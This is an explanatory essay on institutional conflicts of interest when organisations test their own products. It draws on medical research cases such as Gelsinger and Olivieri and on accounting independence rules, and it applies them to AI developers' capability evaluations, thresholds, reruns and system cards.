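# Conflicts of interest when an organisation both builds and audits its own products

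## What is a conflict of interest, and when does an organisation have one?

A conflict of interest exists when someone whose judgement others rely on also has a stake in what they conclude. A familiar example is a doctor who prescribes a drug while taking fees from its maker. Organisations have conflicts of interest too, often because they check products they make themselves. Drug companies pay for trials of their own drugs, banks estimate how risky their own loans are, and artificial intelligence (AI) companies test their own models for dangerous abilities before offering them to customers. The maker usually understands the product better than anyone else, which is a good reason for it to do some of the testing, but it also earns more if the product passes.

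### Primary and secondary interests

*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), by the political philosopher Dennis Thompson, gives a widely used definition. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research, which are Thompson's examples as quoted in *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research* (Spevick, 2003). A secondary interest is something else the professional may want, most obviously financial gain.

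Sixteen years later, a committee of US medical experts adopted the idea in the Institute of Medicine's *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009), defining a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence on actions as well as on judgement. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, made a similar change and added that the risk must be substantial and the belief in it reasonable. The differences are small, but the later wordings make clearer that a conflict is a risk, known from experience with similar cases, and that it exists before anybody has done anything wrong.

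Most secondary interests, such as a company's interest in revenue or a scientist's in recognition, are respectable. They become a problem only when someone making a professional decision gives them more weight than the primary interest. Rules concentrate on money because people can count it, though Thompson did not think it more corrupting than ambition or loyalty to friends.

Some hard choices look like conflicts of interest but are not. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, the National Academies committee's chapter of definitions, gives the example of a doctor whose patient carries a contagious disease. The doctor must weigh the patient's confidentiality against other people's safety, and both have a fair claim to come first. An AI developer faces a similar dilemma if it hesitates to publish details of a dangerous ability because they would help attackers as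 well as defenders, but it has a conflict of interest if it hesitates because publishing them would delay a launch.

People who are told they have a conflict of interest often feel accused and reply that they would never let money sway them. Thompson argues that this may well be true but does not help, because outsiders cannot see motives, decision-makers are not always aware of their own, and an inquiry thorough enough to uncover them would be intolerably intrusive. "Judge my results, not my finances" is a better reply, but most people affected by a medical decision cannot judge the results, and those who can may only be able to do so after the damage is done. Good reasons also often support more than one decision, and people's acceptance then depends on whether they trust the person who made it. Good character therefore does not remove a conflict, though it may well prevent the harm. If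 the money does distort the result, that is a different and worse problem, such as scientific misconduct or bribery.

Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judged by how likely undue influence is and how much harm would follow from it. Influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows in value, as the relationship gets longer and closer, and as the person has more discretion. A laboratory technician, for example, has less room to bias a trial than the lead investigator, who decides which patients may enter and how to analyse the data. The harm depends on what is at stake and how many people the decision affects, and it is usually smaller if somebody else can review the decision. The committee added that these reviewers must be effective, independent and free of conflicts themselves.

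### When the organisation holds the stake

It is often easy to find someone impartial to deal with an individual's conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher tests a heart drug and owns shares in the company that makes it. Her university can require her to sell the shares or give the trial to a colleague who owns none, and the people who decide this have nothing to gain either way. If the university owns the shares instead, it has an institutional conflict of interest, and replacing her with a colleague achieves little because the colleague works for the same university.

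Under the Institute of Medicine committee's definition, an institution can have a conflict of interest in two ways. The institution may have interests of its own, such as a patent on the drug or equity in the company. Or a senior official who acts for the institution may have a personal stake. The committee gave the hypothetical example of a dean who has a large holding in a device company and decides on appointments and laboratory space. Such conflicts are not unusual. A 2003 study by Bekelman and colleagues, cited in a US Office of Research Integrity teaching text, found that about two-thirds of academic institutions held equity in start-ups that sponsored research at the same institutions. The committee added that independent review is harder for institutional conflicts because the officers who would arrange it may themselves benefit.

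The definition fits a company that tests its own product, even though the company exists to sell that product. This is less obvious than in the case of a university, whose shares are plainly secondary because it exists for research and teaching. But Thompson tied the primary interest to the purpose of the activity, which here is the test. A company that publishes a safety test invites other people to rely on it, so accuracy has to come first when it runs the test.

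### Five threats

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) sorts threats to an accountant's objectivity and other professional duties into five categories. It uses the same categories for threats to an auditor's independence. The examples below are IESBA's and concern accountants employed by a company.

| Threat | What may happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | A financial or other interest sways her judgement | She takes part in the company's bonus scheme |
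| Self-review | She fails to assess properly some earlier work, her own or a colleague's, on which she now relies | She decides how to account for a merger after doing the feasibility study that supported it |
| Advocacy | She promotes her employer's position until her objectivity suffers | She has the chance to manipulate a prospectus to get better financing |
| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes her too accepting of other people's work | She has worked for years with the people who influence business decisions |
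| Intimidation | Real or perceived pressure deters her from acting objectively | She faces dismissal over a disagreement about an accounting principle |

One situation can produce several threats, or all of them. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, published by the International Federation of Accountants, gives an example. A manufacturer's director of accounting policy is reviewing the chief executive's plan to enter a new market and has found emails that hint at bribes. The chief executive has promised large bonuses if the team gets the job done, "whatever it takes". If earnings do not improve, there will be layoffs, and the director's own team is a likely target. The director may have helped to draw up the plan, may trust the chief executive after working together for years, and may feel obliged to present the plan favourably.

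A whole company can be in this position when it audits its own product. For example, an AI developer's employees may test its models. Their pay and any shares they hold depend on the company's success, which is self-interest. They assess what their own organisation built, which is self-review. IESBA's definition of self-review covers work by anyone in the same organisation, so using a colleague from another team does not remove the threat. IESBA also lists technology the employer designed as a source of this threat. The company that reports on the model's safety also advertises the model, which creates a risk of advocacy. The testers know the builders and may take their competence on trust, and the testers' managers can overrule or dismiss them.

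IESBA wrote these categories for accountants, and its code does not bind AI developers. The five categories also don't show how large each threat is. IESBA requires an accountant to judge whether a threat is at an acceptable level. If it is not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards or give up the task. A company cannot remove the cause while it still builds the product, so it can only apply safeguards or let someone else do the test.

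### Independence, and who counts as outside

IESBA requires auditors to be independent in two senses. Independence of mind, often called independence in fact, means that nothing improper affects the reviewer's conclusion. Independence in appearance means that a reasonable and informed third party would be unlikely to conclude that the reviewer was compromised. Either can exist without the other. A scrupulous tester with a large shareholding in the company may reach the same conclusion she would have reached without it, but outsiders would still be right to discount her report. A reviewer with no ties to the company may privately admire it and go easy on it.

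Thompson objected to rules against "even the appearance of a conflict of interest" for two reasons. He thought such talk makes an apparent conflict sound milder than an actual one, when people must always judge a conflict from the circumstances because they cannot see motives. He also worried that it lets anyone with a suspicion make a charge. IESBA's test largely meets this second objection, because its imagined third party knows all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or ought to know, so an uninformed suspicion does not count. On that reading, Thompson's position is close to the accountants', and appearance matters because most people who rely on a review will never have anything else to judge by.

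An internal reviewer can have independence of mind but will struggle to show it, because she is on the organisation's payroll, even if she works in a separate team with its own line to the board. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) notes that when AI companies evaluate how their own models handle sensitive content, the work is often sophisticated and open, but the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity. (The paper also promotes its authors' own method of outside evaluation, so they have a secondary interest too.) *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accordingly reserves the auditing of leading AI companies for independent third parties, which could include non-profits, accounting firms, security-testing firms and government bodies.

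A reviewer can be outside the company and still depend on it, though. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form. An outside body may also sell the developer advice and then audit the result, which is a form of self-review. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) treated it as obvious that one organisation should not do both.

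### A developer with six roles

Suppose a developer trains a new model and worries that it could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The developer writes a test of 100 tasks on which such a person would need help. It sets a capability threshold of 60 tasks, the level of dangerous ability at which it has said it will apply stronger safeguards. It runs the test, and the model completes 54 tasks. It decides to release the model with ordinary safeguards. Finally, it writes the system card, which reports the model's tests and safety findings, and states there that the model fell below the threshold.

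Even if everything on the card is true, a reader who relies on it has to trust one company that these were the right 100 tasks, that there was good reason to set the threshold at 60 when 50 would have changed the outcome, and that the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed. A stake in the answer can bias each of these choices without any dishonesty. The conflict is severe by the Institute of Medicine's criteria, because the launch is worth a lot of money, the harm could reach a great many people, and the company has wide discretion and answers to no independent reviewer.

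Actual arrangements can come close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's safety framework for its own models. The team that runs the evaluations tells senior leadership if a model exceeds what Amazon calls a Critical Capability Threshold. The report goes to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president for the model development team, who is in charge of building the model. Senior leadership then approves the safeguards and decides whether to release the model. The review gave Amazon a score of 10% on whether it has designated people who can advise and challenge management on risk.

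Different bodies could hold most of these roles.

| Role | Who holds it in the example | Where it could sit |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model | The developer | The developer |
| Write the test | The developer | Government AI safety institutes and standards bodies |
| Set the threshold | The developer | A public body, using the developer's risk analysis and outsiders' challenges to it |
| Run the test | The developer | An outside evaluator that the developer pays for but does not choose |
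| Decide on release | The developer | A regulator |
| Write the system card | The developer | The developer, with the outside evaluator publishing its own findings |

Some people already advocate parts of this division. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path in which companies first share their own results, third parties such as the safety institutes later run tests too, and regulators might eventually authorise the release of high-risk models. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends to legislators that companies fund evaluations without choosing the evaluator. Some participants at the risk-modelling workshop wanted developers to supply at least the baseline analysis for thresholds, and outside evaluators to be free to check and dispute it using their own information.

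The case for moving a role out of the company is stronger for some roles than for others. Thompson accepted that the discoverer of a new treatment may have to help design the trial, even if she holds the patent, because the trial might not be scientifically valid without her. A similar argument probably applies to writing the test. The developer's engineers know how they trained the model and where it is likely to be strong, and outsiders working without them could easily write a worse test. The argument is much weaker for keeping the threshold or the release decision inside the company, because those depend on how much risk other people should have to bear, and knowing the model well gives the engineers no special authority on that.

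## Why is an organisation's conflict harder to oversee than a person's?

An employee with a conflict of interest can disclose it to a superior, stay out of the decision (recusal), sell whatever gives her the stake (divestment), or hand the work to a colleague (reassignment). These four standard remedies all depend on people around her who do not share the stake. Somebody has to read her disclosure and act on it, and somebody has to make the decision in her place. If the organisation itself has the conflict, everyone inside it may share the stake.

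### The death of Jesse Gelsinger

In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in an early trial of a gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. *Institutional Conflicts of Interest in Academic Research* (Resnik, 2015) describes the financial interests involved. James Wilson directed the university's gene-therapy institute and was one of the trial's investigators. He and the university each had a large shareholding in Genovo, a company that paid for gene-therapy studies at the university, and both owned patents on gene-therapy methods.

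*Institutional conflicts of interest in health-related research* (Haarmann, Kugler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 48 publications, adds that Genovo funded the institute, which paid for the trial. The investigators did not tell participants about these interests when asking for their consent. Gelsinger's family sued Wilson and the university, alleging that they had not properly informed Gelsinger of the risks or the financial stakes. The case is a good test of the four remedies because one of the investigators and his employer had much the same stake, though none of this proves that money led anyone to take a risk they would otherwise have avoided.

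If Wilson had disclosed his shares to a dean, he would have been telling someone whose employer also stood to gain from the trial. A university can still disclose its conflict to outsiders, such as funders, journals and the patients who volunteer. But a patient who learns of the conflict can refuse to take part but can't change how the trial is run. Resnik notes that most journals ask authors about their own interests but not their institution's. Even so, institutions surveyed by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used disclosure more often than any other remedy, according to Policy & Medicine's summary of the findings, *HHS OIG* (2011).

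A university comes closest to recusal when it declines to host the research. *Conflicts of Interest in Human Subjects Research*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2002 recommendation by a task force of the Association of American Medical Colleges that universities do this if a conflict remains after they have separated their finances from their oversight of research, unless there are compelling reasons to go ahead. The University of Rochester's policy, which the Institute of Medicine committee cited, indicates what might count as a compelling reason. Under that policy, the case for going ahead is stronger if several institutions share the work, if few of the patients are under the university's supervision, or if the research needs investigators who are hard to find elsewhere.

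A university can decline a trial because the trial is only one of its many activities. A company cannot avoid decisions about its own product in the same way. It can pay a hospital to run the trial (though sponsored drug trials have their own biases), but it must still decide what to do with the result. Similarly, an AI developer that hands over every safety test to outsiders must still decide whether to keep training and selling the model.

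Divestment is also easier for a university, which could sell its shares in a company like Genovo and still be a university. For a company, the equivalent would be to sell the product, and then it would no longer be testing its own. Resnik discusses a milder version for universities, in which a separate private foundation holds the shares and patents. He concedes that this reduces the conflict without removing it, because the foundation and the university may share trustees and their leaders will probably know one another. Institutions seem reluctant to make such arrangements. In the inspector general's survey, the recommendation they had adopted least often from HHS's 2004 guidance on financial interests was to let an independent organisation hold or administer those interests.

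The remaining option is reassignment, such as a firewall that puts the people who manage the money and the people who oversee the research in different offices. The 2002 task force thought this separation essential to any credible policy. In a survey of medical schools, 94% of respondents reported arrangements to separate research from investment management, and 61% reported the same for technology transfer, the licensing of inventions to companies. A firewall probably helps, since an official who does not know which shares the university owns cannot favour them. It protects less against pressure from above, because both offices answer to the same president.

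Resnik gives a hypothetical example of such pressure. A university owns stock in a company whose medical device it is about to test. The vice president for research and the dean of the medical school write to the committee that protects human subjects, endorse the study, and ask to attend the meeting. The committee's members fear that refusing approval or demanding changes could hurt their careers. Resnik suggests confidential meetings and minutes that do not identify who said what. These measures would shield the members from an angry dean, but the members would still work for an institution that gains if the device succeeds.

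### The Institute of Medicine's reasons

The Institute of Medicine committee gave several reasons in 2009 why an institution's conflicts of interest are harder to manage than a person's. It was writing about universities, hospitals and medical societies, and not all of its reasons apply equally well to companies.

An organisation's conflicts are hard to oversee partly because they are hard to find. In a large university, no single person or office knows all the financial interests. The technology transfer office knows about the patents, the investment office about the shares, purchasing about the equipment contracts, and each department about its own gifts, so somebody has to make an inventory. The inspector general's survey suggests that many institutions had not done so. Of 69 institutions with a written policy on their own conflicts, 15 (22%) identified at least one, compared with 3 of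 the 87 (3%) without a policy. The institutions without policies may not have been looking, or institutions with more money at stake may be more likely to write a policy, or both. Resnik and his colleagues found that policies were more common at universities with more research funding, which fits the second explanation. A company that tests its own product hardly has this problem, since everyone there knows what it sells.

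The committee's next reason was that the officers who would arrange a review may themselves benefit, since their reputation and tenure may depend on the institution's finances. Sometimes the officials who manage the institution's conflicts also oversee its patents and research grants, so they would have to turn down money that it is their job to bring in.

The American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42% of its 2006–07 budget, or $34 million, to come from the pharmaceutical industry. It calculated that doing without any industry money would mean raising members' annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. The academy's leaders depend on the members who would pay those dues, so they had a reason to keep the industry money even if none of them personally received any. Medical societies can choose to limit their reliance on such money. The Society for General Internal Medicine limited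 outside funding to 33% of its operating budget, with at most 10% from health-care companies together and 5% from any one of them.

Officials can also justify an institution's gains more easily than their own. A researcher who keeps shares in a drug company is plainly enriching herself, but a dean who keeps a profitable licence can tell herself, often rightly, that the money will pay for research and patient care. The committee thought serious conflicts escape careful review because people accept this plausible argument without checking whether the arrangement does the mission more harm than good. An AI developer can similarly argue that revenue from its models pays for safety research, which may be true but doesn't show whether a particular model is safe to sell.

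The public may also be more forgiving of an organisation's conflict than a person's. The committee quoted Emanuel and Steiner, who argued in 1995 that society wants hospitals and universities to find resources and so "may not view this as self-interested behavior". Officials who face little criticism have less reason to worry about the conflict. Emanuel and Steiner's claim is an argument, not a survey finding, and the committee added that the tolerance may only be initial. The argument seems weaker for companies, because people expect them to seek profit and can discount their claims accordingly. It may be stronger for a company that presents itself as working for the public good.

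The committee concluded that nobody who makes decisions inside an institution is fully free of its conflicts, and that "it is not possible to establish a fully independent process" for assessing them. This conclusion probably applies more to companies than to universities. A professor of history has little to gain from a university's drug patent, but almost everyone at a company with one main product depends on that product for their salary.

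An institution's unmanaged conflict can also hurt more people than an individual's. Resnik points out that lax oversight or a corporate gift with conditions may affect dozens of people. The committee added that public criticism of an institution can cast unfair doubt on researchers there who were not involved.

### When a university investigates its own

The problem is easiest to see when a university investigates one of its own researchers. Resnik argues that leaders may be reluctant to look hard at a scientist who brings in millions of dollars in grants, since a finding of misconduct could cost the university that money and damage its reputation. In another of his hypothetical cases, a junior colleague accuses such a scientist of fabricating data. The dean and the official reviewing the allegation drop it, and when the colleague accuses them of a cover-up, she loses her job.

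Haarmann and colleagues recount the case of Robert Sprague, a researcher with a grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health, who told the institute he suspected that his collaborator Stephen Breuning had falsified research. The institute contacted the University of Pittsburgh, where Breuning then worked. After a few meetings the university found no serious fault, but it had looked at his earlier research at another institution instead of his work at Pittsburgh. Three years later the institute concluded that Breuning had engaged in serious scientific misconduct. It also criticised Sprague for failing to supervise him, and Sprague lost his grant after 17 years of continuous funding.

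Haarmann and colleagues use this case to illustrate a conflict over reputation, which a university cannot sell as it could sell shares. The financial interest is easier to see in another of their cases. Nancy Olivieri, who led a drug trial in Toronto, tried to warn of major safety risks. By their account, the University of Toronto removed her from her position instead of supporting her, while the drug's maker, Apotex, was supporting the university's new medical centre.

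Such cases show that an outside investigator can reach a different conclusion from the university's. Denmark and Sweden have national boards that investigate research misconduct, so a university there does not have to judge such a case itself. The cases do not show how often universities protect their own scientists, because they became known when somebody persisted or an outside body disagreed. A university that investigates a valuable scientist properly gets much less attention.

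### How the rules left institutions out

In 1995 the US Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health, issued rules on conflicts of interest. Researchers had to disclose significant financial interests to their university, which had to manage, reduce or eliminate any conflicts and report them to the funding agency. The rules covered only individuals, and the Institute of Medicine committee noted that they left out institutions deliberately. In effect, the government relied on universities to oversee their researchers impartially and had no rule for cases where the university itself had a conflict.

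The Association of American Medical Colleges tried to fill the gap with recommendations in 2002, but its members were slow to follow them. When it surveyed the deans of all 125 US medical schools in 2006, 86 replied. Only 38% of the responding schools had a policy that covered the institution's own financial interests, though another 37% were working on one. About 29% of the existing policies did not apply to senior officials, and 34% did not apply to members of the governing board, who would be the natural people to review everyone else. Grant's *Conflict policies raise data challenges* quotes David Korn, who led the association's work on the subject, as saying that institutions "are struggling" to decide how to deal with such conflicts.

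In 2009 the Institute of Medicine committee asked NIH to make rules on institutions' own conflicts of interest, including a duty to report the conflicts they found and how they had handled them. NIH left these conflicts out of the revision it proposed in 2010 because it thought the subject needed further consideration. The inspector general then made much the same request.

The final revision, HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (August 2011), made the rules for researchers stricter, for example by lowering the general threshold for a reportable interest from $10,000 to $5,000 and requiring training at least every four years. It still did not cover the university's own interests. One commenter on the draft worried that it was inconsistent with federal procurement rules, which cover conflicts at organisations that sell to the government. HHS replied that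 the rules did not clash because its own were about investigators. So the government already had rules for an organisation's conflicts when it bought services, but its main rules for the medical research it funded did not cover them.

One argument against extending them was Policy & Medicine's warning that too many requirements could drive institutions out of medical research or send the research abroad. That worry is reasonable for heavy rules, but the Institute of Medicine committee had said its proposed rules need not be highly prescriptive. NIH never adopted them. HHS OIG's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest at NIH Grantees*, the inspector general's page for the 2011 report, lists the recommendation as "Closed Unimplemented" on 3 April 2024.

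Without a federal requirement, institutions have made their own choices. The Canadian figure below comes from *Conflict of Interest Policies at Medical Schools and Teaching Hospitals*, a systematic review by Fabbri, Hone and colleagues (2021).

| Institutions | Date | Share with a policy on the institution's own conflicts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian medical schools, teaching hospitals and parent universities | 2005–06 | 41 of 74 (55%) | Fabbri and colleagues |
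| US medical schools that replied | 2006 | 38% | Institute of Medicine |
| US institutions with NIH grants that replied | Published 2011 | 69 of 156 (44%) | Policy & Medicine |
| 100 leading US research institutions | 2014 | 28 of 100 | Haarmann and colleagues |

Outside Canada, most of the institutions in each survey had no such policy. Each survey covered different institutions, so the numbers do not show a decline. The two middle figures may also be too high, because institutions with a policy are probably more willing to answer questions about it. According to Haarmann and colleagues, European surveys from 2018 and 2019 found conflict-of-interest policies that did not address institutions.

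There has been little sign of improvement since. In *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies*, Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues (2026) graded the policies of 30 leading US medical schools and found no significant change in the average score between 2014 and 2023. Their scale mostly measures how schools handle individuals' ties to industry, such as gifts and consulting, so it is only indirect evidence about institutions. They also checked industry payments to 120 deans, who are among the senior officials whose personal stakes count as institutional conflicts. In 2023, 20 of the deans had taken industry money, 14 of them more than $5,000.

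### A board committee with one outsider

The Institute of Medicine committee knew that full independence was impossible, so it looked for the least conflicted people available and chose the governing board. It recommended that each board set up a standing committee on institutional conflicts, whose members have no relevant conflicts themselves. At least one member should have relevant expertise and be neither on the board nor employed by the institution. The standing committee should report to the full board every year, and the board should publish the report with confidential details removed.

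There are good reasons to have trustees oversee a university's conflicts of interest. They are further from daily financial pressure than a president or dean, they can see confidential information about the whole institution's finances, and they can reject a questionable deal because the board has the final say. Resnik notes that some universities give the job to the committee that already deals with researchers' conflicts, which may know the subject well but might be unable to stop the university from entering such a deal.

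Trustees are not disinterested either. Resnik lists the institution's financial solvency among the things they must protect, along with its integrity and reputation, so even a trustee who owns no shares has a duty to consider its finances. Some also have personal stakes, and Resnik cites a 2010 study which found that a quarter of private US colleges and universities had financial ties with companies connected to their trustees. He thinks boards can manage these conflicts if trustees disclose their interests, stay out of the decisions concerned and, in some cases, sell their holdings. These remedies should work tolerably well for an individual trustee's conflict, because the other trustees can enforce them, but they don't address the interest in the institution's solvency that all the trustees share.

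The outside member is supposed to help with that, but the recommendation requires only one and gives her no veto, so the other members could outvote her every time. The board also sets up the committee and presumably chooses her. She can still ask awkward questions, and her presence makes it harder for colleagues to treat a doubtful arrangement as normal. The 2002 task force also wanted members of the public on such committees, mainly to make the work more transparent and credible.

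In practice, employees would still do much of the work. The Institute of Medicine committee accepted that trustees may be poorly suited to daily oversight and special investigations, and allowed them to delegate the daily work to a group of faculty and staff. That group could report to an officer with no direct responsibility for investments, technology transfer or research. The trustees would then rule on the conflicts that employees had found and chosen to pass on.

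The published report may be the most useful part of the proposal, because it gives outsiders something to check. The committee hoped members would be more careful if they knew a later investigation or news story could expose what they had missed. It wanted the institution to omit material for confidentiality only rarely, though the institution would decide what to omit.

So the arrangement is better than review by a dean or a vice president, but it is not independent, and the committee did not claim it was. It would probably be weaker in a company, because part of the directors' job is to look after the owners' returns. Boards and safety committees at AI companies face the same problem.

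Even in medicine, nobody seems to have tested how well oversight of institutional conflicts works. The Institute of Medicine committee found no systematic research on these conflicts or on the effects of policies about them. Fabbri and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2020 for studies of conflict-of-interest policies, for individuals or institutions, at medical schools and teaching hospitals. They found 22 studies, none of which measured whether a policy had changed research or teaching. Haarmann and colleagues reported in 2026 that evidence on the recommended remedies "remains limited". Of the 48 publications they reviewed, 45 offered recommendations, but most of these were vague, and the empirical work often consisted of case reports.

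When critics of the 2011 revision complained about a similar lack of evidence, HHS answered that its rules were meant to prevent bias and did not require proof of it first. That is a fair reason to have some rule, since bias is hard to detect afterwards and the harm to patients may be permanent. But it does not help anyone choose between a board committee with one outsider and review by a body the institution does not control.

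## How does testing one's own product bias the result, even without dishonesty?

A company that tests its own product can reach the wrong answer without anybody lying. It suffers only part of the harm from a mistake, it knows more about the product than outsiders do, and it usually decides what counts as a pass. Its testers also make many small choices, and a slight bias in each can add up to a large error.

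### Who bears the cost of a mistake

Suppose an AI developer's engineers think a new model has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. A few more months of work would remove the danger, but the delay would cost the company $50 million. If the harm occurred, the company would bear a tenth of it through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the rest.

| | The company | Everyone together |
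|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss from releasing now, at 2% | $20 million | $200 million |
| Cost of delay | $50 million | $50 million |
| Probability at which delay breaks even | 5% | 0.5% |

The company does better by releasing the model now, because it expects to lose $20 million if it does and would lose $50 million by waiting. The total expected loss from release, including the company's share, is $200 million, four times the cost of the delay. Without anyone making an error or hiding anything, the company saves an expected $30 million and leaves other people with an expected loss of $180 million.

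The break-even probability is the cost of delay divided by the loss if the harm occurs. When the probability of harm is between 0.5% and 5%, the company gains from a release that leaves society as a whole worse off. This also affects how much the company will want to spend on testing. If a better test could only show whether the risk is 0.2% or 3%, the company has no commercial reason to pay for it, because it would release the model either way, even though the result matters to the people who bear the other nine-tenths of the harm.

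The numbers are invented, and different ones would narrow or widen the gap. If the delay also cost customers $100 million, the break-even point for everyone together would rise to 1.5%. If courts made the company pay for half the harm, its own break-even point would fall to 1%. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so the share it pays may shrink in the worst disasters. Many safety testers also care about the harm, whoever bears it, but they then have to persuade their employer to give up money.

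### Who holds the information

The developer knows which tests it tried and which results it left out, but outsiders usually see only what it publishes. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes companies' internal evaluations as more mature than independent ones, but warns that organisations may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be.

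In theory, outsiders can protect themselves by assuming that a company that withholds its results has bad ones. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument in 1981. Suppose companies can publish a verified safety score between 0 and 100, and every score is equally likely. If buyers assume that a silent company has an average score of 50, any company with a higher score will publish it. The companies that stay silent then average only 25, so those above 25 publish too, and so on until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers therefore get the information without a law requiring companies to disclose it.

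Another economist, Ronald Dye, showed in 1985 how this can fail. Some silent companies may have no result to publish, and outsiders cannot tell them from companies that have a bad one. Suppose everyone knows that half the companies ran the test, but not which ones. A company that ran it will publish a score above about 41 and hide anything lower. Buyers are right to value a silent company at about 41, because 29% of the silent companies are hiding a bad score, while the rest never ran the test and would score 50 on average. Even if 90% of companies ran the test, those with scores below about 24 could still benefit from hiding them.

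AI safety tests are closer to Dye's case. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. If a system card does not mention a danger, the developer may have looked for it and found nothing, found it and left it out, or never looked.

One remedy is to make developers announce their tests in advance, so that a missing result looks suspicious. The Alignment Research Center recommended something similar in a comment that NTIA quotes. It wanted AI companies that audit themselves to state publicly which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found any.

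BSA, a trade association for software companies, warned NTIA that a duty to publish internal assessments would make them less thorough. BSA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the worry is reasonable. A company that must publish its findings may prefer not to look, and in Dye's model a company that has not run the test can survive any suspicion it faces. A duty to publish therefore works better alongside a duty to run the test.

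### Who sets the pass mark

Somebody has to decide which test scores are good enough. Because its own break-even point is 5%, the company in the earlier example could sincerely regard a 4% chance of disaster as acceptable. That is eight times the level at which everyone together would prefer to wait. The company's pass mark would be too lenient even if its engineers measured the risk perfectly.

Bias also depends on when the developer sets the threshold for an acceptable score. A developer that has already seen its model's score will probably find the arguments for a threshold just above it more persuasive than the arguments for one just below. Setting the threshold before testing removes that temptation, but developers sometimes have good reason to revise it later, because a test may turn out to be easier or less relevant than they thought. An outsider who sees only the new threshold can't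 tell whether the developer had a good reason to change it.

### Choices during a test

Even with a fixed threshold, the testers must decide what to test, how hard to push the model, when to repeat a test, how to interpret the answers and what to publish.

A developer testing whether its model helps with biological weapons could use the finished model or an earlier version that is easier to work with. It could ask the model for written plans or run a slower and more expensive trial in which volunteers use the model's advice. If the team has two weeks, the easier option may be sensible in both cases. But an accurate result about an earlier model's written plans may be weak evidence of what a patient user could do with the product on sale.

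Testers must decide how hard to work at elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. The company's incentive to work hard at it differs between tests. If the company wants a high score on a programming benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, it has good reason to try better prompts, give the model better tools and let it attempt each task many times. If it is testing whether the model can help with weapons, a low score is more convenient, and the testers can stop once they have made what seems a reasonable effort. A low score may then mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers stopped too early.

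Readers need to know how hard the testers tried, but they often can't tell. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) graded 20 evaluation reports on leading AI models, published by developers and outside bodies between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report a score of 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it described various aspects of the work. The average was 1.15 for the procedures used but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, which include time, money and computing power. Only some reports described in detail the scaffolding (the software and tools that surround the model during a test). The grades measured reporting, not test quality, so a badly documented evaluation might still have been good.

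### Reruns

The software used to test models often breaks. A model may seem to fail a safety test because the program that marks its answers has a bug, so engineers who see a surprising failure will naturally check for bugs and run the test again. They are much less likely to check after a pass, because it is the result they hoped for.

Suppose a test detects a hazardous model 80% of the time, so the model has a 20% chance of passing a single run. Now suppose the engineers treat each failure as a suspected bug and repeat the test, up to three runs in all, but accept the first pass. The model is caught only if it fails all three runs, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The engineers may have had an honest reason for each rerun, but the reruns raised the model's chance of passing from 20% to about 49%.

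This assumes that the runs are independent. If the test misses the hazard for a lasting reason, such as lacking the right question, reruns will miss it too and the chance of clearing stays at 20%. Most real cases probably fall in between. The engineers might also suspect a bug in only some of the failures. If they rerun half the failures, still with three runs at most, the hazardous model clears about 31% of the time.

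The harm comes from repeating only the failed tests, not from reruns in themselves. If the engineers always ran the test three times and went by the majority, the hazardous model would clear only about 10% of the time, which is better than a single run. Repeating only the failures does help the company, because it almost eliminates false alarms. If a safe model wrongly fails one run in ten, it has only one chance in a thousand of failing all three. A company that loses money from every false alarm, and bears a tenth of the harm from a miss, could easily come to regard the rule as good engineering.

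A better rule would require the engineers to find the bug before they discard a failure, and to look equally hard for bugs after a pass. They could also log every run, so that a reader who sees a single pass can tell whether it was the first run or the third.

### Ambiguous results

Some answers are hard to mark. If a model gives a dangerous recipe with one wrong step, a tester can call the answer a failure or decide that a determined user would correct the mistake. Psychologists have studied how a person's role affects such judgements.

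In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 professional auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Some learned that the company had hired them as its auditor, and others that they were working for an outside investor considering buying in. Nine auditors later withdrew their answers. Among the rest, those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, and those working for the investor 21%.

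The difference is modest but notable, because the auditors only imagined their employer and no real client would reward them. They also had reasons to be on guard against bias, since the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The auditors hired by the company also tended to value its accounts more favourably, but that difference was not statistically significant.

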